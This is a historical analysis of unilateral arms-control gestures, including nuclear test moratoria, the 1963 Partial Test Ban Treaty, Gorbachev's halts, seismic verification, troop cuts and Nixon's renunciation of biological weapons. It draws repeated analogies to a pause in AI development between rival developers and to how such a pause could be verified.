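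Secret preparation is also a danger in an AI pause. A company can clean its data, improve its code and install more chips during a pause, and all of this looks like ordinary business. Staying ready to resume is easier for an AI developer, at least during a partial pause, because its staff and computers have other work to do. Staying ready also proved more feasible for the US than Kennedy had claimed. From 1963 to 1993 the government maintained ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff so that it could resume atmospheric testing in an emergency, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. Continued underground testing kept its weapons scientists occupied.

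### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty

Kennedy tried a smaller gesture first. On 26 January 1963, he postponed underground tests in Nevada while negotiators met (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). He gave up only a little time because the US stayed ready to test, and he repeated that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium.

The talks failed over the number of inspections. The US and Britain asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory in 1960 and later came down to between eight and ten. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies, and Eisenhower had in fact valued inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into the country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that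 we were in a relatively weak position". An AI developer that was behind might resist inspection for the same reason, even if it had stopped training.

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that the US would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries also refrained. This was another moratorium without inspectors, but it applied only to tests that would be easy to detect. The US gave up little militarily, because it had carried out its atmospheric series the year before, could go on testing underground, and could resume as soon as anyone else tested in the atmosphere. The move was riskier politically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had argued in April for energetic testing in all environments, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a treaty.

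Khrushchev called Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963 the best by any American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would require no inspections. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs had won assurances about continued testing and better monitoring. France and China refused to sign.

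### The Kennedy experiment

In his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of whether conciliatory gestures can reduce hostility, and argued that they can. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), which draws on the article, reports that Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech. The two governments agreed on a hotline within another five days. The Belfer Center also lists matching cuts in defence budgets, troops in central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons, though these did not all come in the same summer.

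The exchange slowed in the autumn because, according to Etzioni, it had worked too well. The Soviet Union had begun to offer its own initiatives, and the US government feared losing control of the process. West Germany was objecting more and more, and an election year was approaching.

Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* also describes Kennedy's approach as GRIT. Kennedy may have known Osgood's book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later recalled that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bundy did not hear of GRIT until many years later. If Bundy was right, Kennedy made a single gesture that happened to fit the theory, but he did not plan the series of steps that Osgood thought essential.

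A more serious objection to Etzioni's reading is that much of the agreement was in place before Kennedy spoke. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had already agreed in secret letters to hold high-level talks, which the speech then announced. The US had proposed some form of limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, counted the treaty as a success for unilateral pressure but noted that the Soviet Union had been the first to urge a test ban. Nobody can tell how much Khrushchev was responding to the pledge, the friendly tone of the speech or the prospect of talks.

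Both governments also had reasons to stop that required little trust. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them, but that was not enough by itself. The inspection talks still failed in January 1963, and Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until late spring. Fallout made atmospheric testing unpopular almost everywhere. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was developing its own bomb, and the chief US negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese.

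The treaty also required fairly little of either side, because both could continue testing underground. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had pointed out in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the US test underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Underground tests became routine, and the arms race continued. The episode is therefore good evidence that rivals will give up an activity that is easy to monitor and partly replaceable, but much weaker evidence that a gesture can persuade a rival to accept a serious loss.

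Etzioni's best evidence is the timing. Khrushchev had dismissed a limited ban in the spring, then proposed one three weeks after the speech. The pledge may well have helped change his mind, or at least made it easier for him to change it publicly. It is harder to show that the Soviets took the other steps in return, since that would require evidence that Khrushchev would have kept building bombers if Kennedy had said nothing.

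## The test moratoria of 1985 to 1996

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, and for the next two decades both superpowers used them to develop new warheads. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped these tests too and asked the United States to do the same. The Soviet halt lasted almost 19 months, but the United States kept testing throughout. In October 1991 the Soviet Union announced another halt, when it had already gone nearly a year without testing, and within twelve months France and the United States had stopped as well. If a pause worked mainly by requiring a large sacrifice, the 1985 halt should have been more successful than the 1991 one.

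### Gorbachev's halt

On 29 July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since March, announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. His statement, which the Soviet mission circulated at the United Nations in Safronchuk's *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1985), called on the US to stop on the same day. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the US also refrained. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reports that in April a Soviet message to a private American research centre had suggested a halt from 6 August, but left it unclear whether the Soviet Union would stop alone.

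The United States continued to test, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium in January 1986 until the end of March, in May until 6 August, and in August until 1 January 1987. In December 1986 the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first US test of the new year. The US tested on 3 February 1987 and the Soviet Union on 26 February. By then the US had carried out about 25 tests since the moratorium began.

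The Soviet Union held 27 tests in 1984 and 23 in 1987, so at its usual pace it gave up roughly 35 to 40 tests during the halt. That was a much larger sacrifice than its brief halt of 1958, but it was made in stages. In August 1985 Gorbachev committed to only five months, and the number of forgone tests became large only after another year.

Soviet officials spoke openly about the military disadvantages of halting nuclear tests. An August 1986 analysis by the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, held in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder of Gorbachev's speeches, collected their remarks. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, called the halt risky because it weakened the defences of the side that stopped. General Nikolai Chervov, the General Staff's spokesman on arms control, said that the side that kept testing would gain new information while the other fell significantly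 behind. Both men were talking to foreign journalists, and the Soviet government had reason to exaggerate the sacrifice if it wanted credit for it.

The evidence from inside the Soviet Union is better. Gorbachev assured citizens in two rare television addresses that the halt would not endanger them. The day after the second, the party summoned media and ideology officials to tell them how to explain the halt. The political commentator Alexander Bovin admitted on Soviet television that he was not sure "our military comrades are happy about it". The US analysts concluded that the leadership thought the political benefits outweighed the military risks. Those benefits came largely from critics of US policy in Western Europe and America, and a Soviet government with no interest in a lasting ban would have gained them too.

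### Why the United States refused

American officials gave several reasons for refusing, and declassified papers let us judge which mattered. The Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* (1985), a folder from the files of President Ronald Reagan's Soviet adviser Jack Matlock, contains a draft letter from Reagan to Gorbachev complaining that the timing and manner of the announcement seemed better suited to propaganda than to serious negotiation. The draft adds that the Soviet Union appeared to have sped up its testing just beforehand, which raised doubts about the offer's seriousness. Eisenhower had made much the same complaint in 1958.

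The administration also distrusted the Soviet Union because of its record on earlier test limits. Press guidance from 5 August included a reminder that the Soviet Union had broken the earlier moratorium in 1961. The administration believed that the Soviet Union had also violated the 1963 treaty and had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set for underground tests. In December 1985 Reagan reported a general pattern of Soviet violations, in a passage quoted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

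These were all reasons to doubt the Soviet Union. But Reagan also said publicly that the US had fallen behind in developing new weapons and would join a permanent ban only after catching up, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985). This was already settled policy. A secret directive of August 1982, in the Matlock folder, called testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent". It kept a complete ban as a long-term goal, for when nuclear deterrence had become less essential, and stated that a ban might favour the Soviet Union even if the Soviets complied.

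That last point undercuts the other objections. If the US expected to lose from a ban that both sides obeyed, neither better monitoring nor proof of Gorbachev's sincerity could have changed its answer. The Reagan administration was a racer on nuclear testing and wanted to continue. The moratorium might have persuaded a government that wanted to stop but feared being cheated. The administration was not a racer on everything, since Reagan was eager for deep cuts in the number of nuclear weapons. An AI developer could be similarly inconsistent, willing to hold back a release but not research.

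Gorbachev tried to remove the American objections one at a time. On 5 December 1985 he offered to let US inspectors into the Soviet Union to investigate suspected cheating if the US joined the halt. The offer was vague, but Time reported that it persuaded Reagan to reconsider his refusal even to talk about a test ban. Experts from the two countries met in the summer of 1986, and a Soviet spokesman complained afterwards that the Americans would not discuss the central issue. When Gorbachev extended the year-old halt that August, the State Department repeated that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

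In late July 1985 Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure the yield of a US test with their own instruments. This does not count as reciprocation, because the State Department was already drafting the invitation eleven days before Gorbachev's announcement, according to a White House memo of 18 July, Matlock's *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (1985). The Soviet hint in April may have encouraged the invitation, though. The Soviet Union did not accept, since the visit would have helped to police tests rather than end them.

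The moratorium had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests. It dropped the measure that October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Still, the vote showed that a large group of American politicians would have accepted Gorbachev's offer.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Scientists outside government took up verification. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. They wanted to prove that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The first American instruments were running near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, by mid-July. The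 Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that they made up the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

American and Soviet scientists ran the stations together. They measured the background noise in the ground, which determines how small an explosion an instrument can detect. They also measured how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock. This mattered because high-frequency waves can help to tell a small explosion from an earthquake, but only if they reach the instruments. In September 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity.

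The data were also relevant to the accusation that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, and the conversion depends on the rock. Waves pass more easily through the old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk than through the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger from abroad than an American test of the same yield. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, analysts who overlooked a magnitude difference of 0.3 between the two sites would mistake a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons for one of about 375. US analysts did make a correction, but they argued about its size, and too small a correction made the Soviet Union appear to be violating the limit.

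Instruments inside the Soviet Union helped to settle the argument, as did the discovery that Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, give a more precise estimate of yield.

Letting the Americans in was also a good signal in itself, because foreign seismometers beside the test site would do much more harm to a government that planned to test in secret than to one that did not. A long halt may lack this advantage. However, after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it did not allow the stations to run during its nuclear tests. Three stations also could not rule out a small explosion in a large cavity elsewhere in the country.

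Yevgeny Velikhov, the Soviet scientist who signed the agreement, expected a Soviet team to install similar equipment in Nevada, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. In *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that private organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. That is fair with regard to access. Soviet governments had treated inspectors as spies for decades, yet a private group with no power to make demands got instruments to the main Soviet test site within two months. The group did not have the same success with US policy, and American testing continued.

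### The Joint Verification Experiment

The US government preferred a different method. Under a 1982 directive, American technicians would place instruments within a few metres of a Soviet bomb before it exploded and measure the shock wave in the surrounding ground. The Soviet Union rejected repeated approaches about this in 1983 and 1984. A letter drafted in August 1985 for Secretary of State George Shultz to send to his Soviet counterpart proposed that technical teams first exchange visits. The US would then seek to ratify the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, after which the two countries would negotiate a lower limit on yields.

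In September 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate in roughly this order. On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. In these two tests, called the Joint Verification Experiment, each side could compare the shock-wave method with seismic estimates for an explosion whose yield it had measured at close range. The results helped negotiators finish new inspection rules, and both treaties came into force in December 1990.

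The 150-kiloton treaty limit took 16 years to become legally binding. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the negotiations changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance and set useful precedents. They also accuse opponents of a test ban of exaggerating the uncertainties of seismic monitoring so that testing could continue. The Shultz draft suggests that some officials were more sincere, because the US did ratify the treaties once it had the inspections it wanted. But in January 1990, with those inspections almost agreed, the George H. W. Bush administration said it had found no further limits on testing that would serve US security. Verification was a real obstacle to the 150-kiloton limit but a secondary one to a complete ban.

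The Soviet Union eventually accepted the American agenda. It had asked the US to stop testing, but it got an agreement on how to measure tests. Similarly, if one AI company paused and its rival offered to let outsiders inspect its training runs, the rival would be offering something useful, but not the matching pause that the first company wanted.

### Why the next halts spread

On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev announced a new moratorium of one year. It was part of his reply to Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons the week before, an exchange that the History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes. The Soviet Union gave up little. It had last tested on 24 October 1990, at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Underground Nuclear Testing at Novaya Zemlya*. Semipalatinsk had closed in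 August 1991 after a large protest movement in Kazakhstan. By the standards of signalling theory this was weak evidence of restraint, and yet these were the steps that followed:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 1992 | France suspends testing for the rest of the year, and later extends the halt |
| September 1992 | The United States carries out its last test |
| October 1992 | A US law halts testing until July 1993 |
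| July 1993 | President Bill Clinton extends the US halt until September 1994 |
| October 1993 | China tests |
| March 1994 | Clinton extends the halt for another year |
| January 1995 | Clinton extends it until a test ban treaty comes into force |
| September 1995 to January 1996 | France carries out six tests |
| July 1996 | China carries out its last announced test and declares a moratorium |
| September 1996 | The UN General Assembly adopts the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |

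The Bush administration kept testing for almost a year after the Soviet halt, until Congress forced it to stop with the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. The amendment stopped all testing for nine months, allowed up to 15 more tests before the end of September 1996, mainly to make existing weapons safer, and prohibited testing after that unless another country tested. Bush objected, but the amendment was part of a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, and he signed the bill a month before an election.

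Supporters of the amendment could point out that Russia and France had already stopped testing, which probably helped. But the main change since 1986 was that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and the US was no longer building new types of warhead, so it had less to learn from testing. The US therefore had much less to lose by matching another country's halt. Congress had wanted a halt in 1986 as well, but by 1992 its opponents had lost their best argument, that the US needed to keep up with Soviet weapons.

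Clinton could have used the 15 tests, but in July 1993 he decided not to. He judged that they might improve safety and reliability somewhat, but would also lead other countries to resume testing and damage US efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The concern about proliferation grew as 1995 approached, because the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty then had to decide whether to extend it, and many states without nuclear weapons wanted a test ban in return. The US also began to spend heavily on computer simulation and laboratory experiments as a substitute for testing. Restraint therefore benefited the US whether or not Russia acted in good faith, and over time the US gave up less by not testing.

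### Tests that did not end the others' restraint

Clinton first extended the US moratorium on the condition that no other country tested. China tested three months later, on 5 October 1993. Clinton told the Department of Energy to prepare for a possible test, as he had said he would, but never ordered one, and he extended the moratorium again in March 1994. China tested six more times before it stopped. In 1995 France, under its new president Jacques Chirac, ended a moratorium that had lasted more than three years. Russia, Britain and the United States did not resume testing, though Britain had little choice because it used the US test site in Nevada.

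Part of the reason is that the tests did not threaten the countries that had stopped. The US had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 40, so a few more Chinese explosions could not overturn the American advantage. A company far ahead in AI could tolerate a distant competitor's training run for the same reason, but one with a ten-week lead could not.

China and France had also presented their tests as a final series before a permanent ban. While its series was under way, France was committed to a treaty that would prohibit even the smallest nuclear explosions. The other countries could therefore see the tests as something they had to tolerate to get two latecomers into the treaty. This interpretation was risky because a state that intended to keep testing could also have called its tests a final series. The tests strained the negotiations, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes,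 but both countries stopped when they had said they would.

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994 and made serious progress after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended in 1995. They ended in August 1996 without the required unanimity because India objected. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. Clinton signed it two weeks later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

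The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The US is one of them, and its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The moratoria were supposed to last only until the treaty took effect, but it still hasn't, so states have continued to rely on them. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the five older nuclear powers openly resumed testing in response.

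### The moratoria in late 2026

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. It said it was matching the position of the United States, which had signed in 1996 but never ratified, and that it would test only if the US did. Russia reciprocated by weakening its own commitment, but the moratorium stayed in place.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. But the Department of Energy is responsible for warhead tests, and *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) describes how some people expected explosions while others thought he meant missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify what he meant. An announcement that tests will resume can be as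 ambiguous as a promise to stop them, and rivals may prepare for the worst interpretation.

Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Early in 2026 the US alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The test ban treaty's international monitoring network is already running and works better than its designers expected, but its data on the event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Inspectors could visit the site at short notice if the treaty were in force, but nine of the states that must ratify it first have still not done so.

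Under a policy of testing on an equal basis, the US would copy what it believes its rivals are doing. Like tit for tat, this policy can fail when one side misreads the other, so a mistaken belief about one small explosion in 2020 could end a moratorium that has lasted since 1992. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that other countries would match any American tests and use them to catch up. The Reagan administration feared that a test ban would favour its rival. The US now has the largest store of test data in the world, which gives it more reason to fear that its rivals would gain from a return to testing.

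As of November 2026 no nuclear power had openly resumed testing. Russia's foreign ministry said in September that Russia was still observing its voluntary moratorium (RT, *МИД*, 2026), but it also called American statements about preparing to test a threat to that moratorium (RIA Novosti, *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). On 15 November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that testing could resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond if it did (Moskva 24, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026).

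The US has meanwhile set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how a muffled nuclear test would appear on its instruments (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). It was also discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China in October (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*). If those visits included the test sites, they could make tests at Lop Nur easier to detect, as seismologists began to do for tests at Semipalatinsk in 1986.

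## Unilateral arms reductions and renunciations

Some governments have gone further than halting nuclear tests by cutting troops, destroying weapons or giving up a whole class of them without waiting for an agreement. These steps can be harder to reverse than a pause, since a disbanded division takes longer to rebuild than a test site does to reopen. Like the test moratoria, these five cases are mainly relevant to rivalry between states. For each case, the table lists the first comparable step by a rival, whether or not the original step caused it.

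| Gesture | Size | How far others could check it | First comparable step by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet troop cuts, 1955–1960** | Four announced cuts, 3.3 million men in all | Poorly, because troop numbers were secret until 1960 | None |
| **US renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969** | All stocks and all offensive research | Partly, since secret laboratories are easy to hide | Soviet Union accepts a treaty after 16 months, then secretly breaks it |
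| **Soviet troop cut, December 1988** | 500,000 men, with six tank divisions leaving Eastern Europe | Well, because tank divisions are hard to hide | NATO offers new limits after almost six months |
| **US withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991** | Over 4,000 warheads | Well for bombers on alert, poorly for stored warheads | Soviet Union matches it after eight days |
| **US pledge on anti-satellite tests, April 2022** | One kind of test | Very well, because the tests leave debris in orbit | None from Russia, China or India by the end of 2024 |

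### Khrushchev's troop cuts

Between August 1955 and January 1960, the Soviet Union announced cuts of 640,000, 1.2 million, 300,000 and another 1.2 million men. By Khrushchev's figures, the cuts would reduce its armed forces from 5.76 million to 2.42 million.

Khrushchev explained the last and boldest cut to his colleagues in a private note, now published as *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (1959). He thought a huge army made no sense for a country that had nuclear missiles and did not plan to attack anyone. The cut would free money and labour and strengthen Western politicians who wanted better relations. He expected to gain whether or not the West responded, because keeping large armies would drain Western economies. He wanted to spread the cut over a year or two so the leadership had time to see how things developed. He also considered a part-time militia that could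 collect its weapons from depots and fly to Germany within days. A Western official reading the note would have learned that Khrushchev was sincere about reducing the army but did not think he was giving up much.

Soviet officers suffered most from the cuts. The 1960 cut was to discharge 250,000 of them, and Time's *The Fellow Traveler* reports that most faced much lower incomes and the loss of their pension rights. Nearly two thirds of the officers discharged in earlier cuts had become ordinary workers.

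The Eisenhower administration dismissed the early cuts. Eisenhower said in May 1956 that the Soviets were only imitating his own policy of relying on nuclear weapons and keeping a smaller army. According to Bowen's *Getting Your Message Across* (2021), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought Moscow was cutting troops because the Soviet economy needed workers and because it hoped to weaken support for rearmament in West Germany. In January 1958 the Soviet Union said it would withdraw 41,000 men from East Germany. The State Department suspected that Moscow had sent reinforcements there after the 1956 unrest in Poland and Hungary, and was now taking credit for bringing them home. An AI developer could similarly add a large training run to its plans and then announce that it had postponed the run.

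Secrecy made the cuts harder to believe. According to Soviet documents that Bowen cites, the armed forces had an authorised strength of 4.8 million in 1955, almost a million below the figure Khrushchev later gave. They shrank by about 1.8 million, from 5.4 million at Stalin's death in 1953 to 3.62 million in January 1960, so the government was exaggerating when it announced cuts of 2.1 million since 1955 alone. US intelligence, meanwhile, overlooked some of the real cuts. Until Khrushchev published the total in 1960, it had put Soviet strength at 4.27 million, about 640,000 too high. An AI company that has never disclosed how much computing power it uses for training would have the same difficulty proving that it had cut back.

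Publishing the total size of the Soviet armed forces helped make Khrushchev's new cut credible. Within a week, the CIA accepted his figure as substantially correct in *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* (1960), and expected him to carry out the cut despite opposition from the military. A full intelligence estimate, which the U.S. State Department has published as *Strength of the Armed Forces of the USSR*, added up divisions, ships and aircraft crews and came within 2,000 men of his total. Over the following year, the Americans saw the number of Soviet divisions fall from 175 to about 140.

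Even so, American officials offered nothing in return for the Soviet troop cut. The CIA analysts thought the cut made good military and economic sense for the Soviet Union. They expected it to nearly solve a labour shortage. They also expected total Soviet military spending to rise slightly, because new weapons would cost more than the cut saved. American attention soon returned to Soviet missiles. Charles Coolidge, a lawyer who had reviewed disarmament policy for Eisenhower, had recently advised keeping at least 2.5 million Americans under arms, slightly more than the Soviet Union planned to keep.

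A deeper reason may have been that the United States did not want a disarmament agreement in the mid-1950s, as *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) argues. In that case, the two sides were playing Deadlock, a game in which at least one player prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. A player who values mutual racing at 3 and mutual restraint at 2 would reject even a perfectly enforced agreement. Evangelista's evidence comes mainly from the 1955 treaty talks, and Eisenhower himself would have liked cheaper conventional forces. But Deadlock would explain why better information about the Soviet cuts made so little difference.

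According to Bunn and Holloway's *Arms Control without Treaties* (1998), Khrushchev abandoned the 1960 cut in 1961, after Kennedy asked for more missiles and called up reserves during the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev expected to benefit from a smaller army, so he would probably have made some cuts even if he had been sure of getting no response. But the economy did not compel him to make them so large or to make them unilaterally.

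### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. A few months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by then, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The US program included a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site in Utah. The army destroyed the stocks over the next few years, and much of Fort Detrick turned to cancer research.

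Nixon gave up a working biological arsenal that the United States did not need. A six-month government review had found that biological weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage, Hanson reports. The Pentagon had maintained that it needed them to match the Soviet Union, according to Time's *Banning the Germs*. Without them, the United States could still retaliate with chemical or nuclear weapons.

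The Soviet Union may not have been the main audience for Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that US planners feared poorer countries would acquire these weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, and that Nixon wanted to persuade them that the weapons were of little use, although secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Nixon also faced heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam. These were reasons to renounce the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

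The Soviet government at first insisted that any treaty must also ban chemical weapons. It dropped this demand in March 1971, and the two superpowers and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons probably made the treaty possible, because few governments would have joined a ban while the US kept its arsenal. But he did not start the process, since Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons several months before his announcement.

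The convention provided for no inspections, and from about 1973 the Soviet Union broke its promise by greatly expanding its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

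Signing a ban without inspections was a clear case of pooling, because a government that meant to keep its weapons could also sign, and could even gain by it, since its rivals would relax. The American gesture had not convinced the Soviets either. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the US had just hidden its work more carefully. They could see that Fort Detrick had changed, but they could not rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere.

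This deception hurt the US less than it might have, because the US had been willing to stop alone. An AI developer that halted training only because a competitor had promised to do the same would be in much greater danger, since it might lose its lead before discovering that the competitor had continued in secret.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth of the total, within two years, without waiting for the upcoming arms talks. By 1991 it would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would cut its forces in those countries by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks.

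Gorbachev's withdrawals were more informative than the total size of his cuts. Khrushchev's cuts had left the West wondering whether a smaller army with newer weapons would be just as dangerous, but Gorbachev was removing the forces that an aggressive government would have needed for a surprise attack on Western Europe. Bunn and Holloway point out that the withdrawals went further than NATO's most ambitious proposal of the previous 14 years. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, said that if Gorbachev carried them out, the threat of a surprise attack would practically disappear.

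The cut also carried obvious political risks. Many Soviet commanders opposed it, and Gorbachev won the leadership's consent by outlining his plans without the numbers, according to Bowen. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told senators that if his staff had predicted a week earlier that Gorbachev would cut 500,000, people would have said they were crazy. They had struggled to get people to consider that he might cut 50,000 or 60,000.

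Ronald Reagan, then in his last weeks as president, already believed that Gorbachev was sincere. His successor, George H. W. Bush, took much longer to change his mind about the Soviet Union:

- In January 1989 Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said Gorbachev was interested in making trouble within the Western alliance and had chosen a "peace offensive" as the best way to do it.
- In May Bush said that the Soviet Union would have to earn a new relationship, because it had promised cooperation before and then gone back on its word.
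- In September he signed a directive that called for changes to the Soviet military which the Soviet Union could reverse only at great cost.
- In October US intelligence reported that the withdrawals from Eastern Europe were going ahead as promised and would significantly weaken Soviet forces there.
- In December Bush met Gorbachev in Malta, and only then did his own view begin to shift.

Part of the delay came from doubt about whether Gorbachev would stay in power, which no troop cut could remove. Bush and Scowcroft could accept that he meant what he said and still fear that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse his commitments. Cuts that angered his generals were stronger evidence of his sincerity, but they also made him seem less likely to last. A rival might have the same worry about an AI company whose chief executive had ordered a pause against the wishes of its investors.

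NATO made its first real concession in May 1989, when it offered to negotiate limits on combat aircraft and helicopters after previously refusing to. This is fairly good evidence of reciprocation because it came before the revolutions in Eastern Europe. But NATO made the offer in talks that the two alliances had already agreed to hold, and the Soviet Union had added to the pressure on NATO by accepting much larger cuts in tanks and artillery than NATO would have to make. Soviet commanders thought the response inadequate and complained that the West would not discuss navies, where it was furthest ahead.

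Later Western steps are weaker evidence. In 1990 the US cancelled a new short-range nuclear missile meant to be based in West Germany, and NATO promised to treat nuclear weapons as a last resort. By then the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen and Germany was about to reunite. The missile could reach little beyond East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, so it would have lost most of its purpose even without Gorbachev's UN speech.

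However, the collapse was connected to the gesture. In the same speech, Gorbachev said that every country must be free to choose its own path, and the withdrawal of tanks made it seem less likely that he would use force to keep communist governments in power. The cut may therefore have changed events in Eastern Europe more than opinions in Washington. The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty of November 1990 made many of the reductions binding and added inspections.

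### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, a month after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev, Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons. It would give up its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range missiles, and remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others. Bush also took the country's long-range bombers off alert. Crews taxied them away from their alert areas the next day, and for the first time in over 30 years no US bomber was on alert, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2012).

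Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not make his own depend on them. Only his proposals for talks and a treaty required Soviet participation. According to Koch, who worked on arms control for Bush's National Security Council, Moscow learned of the plan only hours in advance, so the two governments had no time to bargain over the details.

Gorbachev responded eight days later, on 5 October. He promised to withdraw Soviet short-range weapons to central bases and dismantle many of them, and he took bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert. Bunn and Holloway report that observers expected the Soviet Union to withdraw more than 10,000 weapons. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, announced his own the next day. According to Koch's 2018 paper, the US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and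 1994, its fastest large reduction ever.

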